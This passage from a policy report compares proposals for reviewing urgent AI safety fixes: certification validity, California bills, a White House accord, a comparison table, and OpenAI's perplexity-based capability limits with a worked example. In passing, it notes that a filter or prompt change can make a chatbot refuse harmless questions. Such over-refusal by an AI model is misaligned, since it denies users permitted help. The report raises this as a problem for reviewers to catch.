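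A scheme like this fits the third position if the certifier approves a plan for future changes along with the product. Otherwise, every urgent fix leaves it unclear whether the certificate still holds. Suppose a developer earns a certificate in March, rewrites its system prompt in an emergency in April and is sued in May over harm the new version caused. If the certificate still protects the developer, it does so even though nobody checked that version. If it doesn't, developers have a reason not to fix faults. A certifier could avoid both problems by keeping the certificate valid for a week or two after an urgent fix, if the developer submits the fix for review in that time.

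AB 1405, as drafted in 2025, would require AI auditors to register with a state agency before carrying out certain audits, and would give people a way to report auditors' misconduct. It regulates reviewers but doesn't set a time for reviewing a fix, so it fits none of the three positions. Registration wouldn't show whether an auditor is competent, but a public list could save time for a developer that suddenly needed an outside reviewer.

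Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an Accord on Super Intelligence at the White House on 29 September. The accord calls for each company to have internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. According to ITPro, OpenAI presents its agreements with the four evaluators as part of its commitment under the accord to have its safety controls independently assessed. However, the accord is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court. An auditor could find that a company's emergency procedure is poor, but normally only after the company had used it.

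| Proposal | Who reviews | When | Power over a fix | Closest position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draft scale for jailbreaks | The developer; US officials can test new safeguards | During the emergency; the timing of official tests is open | None for outsiders | Release first |
| OpenAI's embedded evaluators | Four outside organisations | During fixed projects lasting weeks or months | None | None |
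| SB 813 (early version) | Private certifiers approved by the state | When certifying a developer or product | Could affect legal protection | Approval in advance |
| AB 1405 (2025 draft) | A state agency registers auditors | Before certain audits | None | None |
| White House accord | An outside auditor and a board committee | Mainly when auditing controls | None in law | Release first, with a later audit |

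### Limits based on capability

Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, have since also proposed common limits on how far AI systems may exceed human abilities, according to InfoCom's Greek report *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). Developers would have to show that they have adequate safeguards each time a model was about to pass a limit. The proposal leaves open who would enforce this and what part governments would play.

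OpenAI suggests basing the limits partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. If a text has *N* words and the model gave each actual word a probability *p*<sub>1</sub>, *p*<sub>2</sub> and so on up to *p*<sub>*N*</sub>, then

perplexity = (1 / (*p*<sub>1</sub> × *p*<sub>2</sub> × … × *p*<sub>*N*</sub>))<sup>1/*N*</sup>.

For three words with probabilities of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1, the product is 0.01 and the perplexity is the cube root of 100, or about 4.6. The model was about as uncertain as if it had been choosing among 4.6 equally likely words each time. Better models have lower perplexity. (In practice, developers usually calculate it for pieces of words.)

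OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that the figures are hard to compare between companies and don't reflect improvements from step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders also can't verify the figures OpenAI has published, because they come from its internal code.

Perplexity would help little in deciding when to review a fix. A stricter filter or a new line in the system prompt doesn't change the model's perplexity on a standard test text, however many harmless questions the chatbot now refuses. A safety fine-tune might change perplexity slightly, but the size of the change wouldn't show whether the model had started refusing the wrong requests. OpenAI would combine perplexity with other tests, and it wants the requirements for passing the first limit to focus on whether people can still monitor what a model is doing. Those requirements would apply when a developer builds a more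 powerful model. Most urgent fixes don't make a model more powerful, so they would pass without review.
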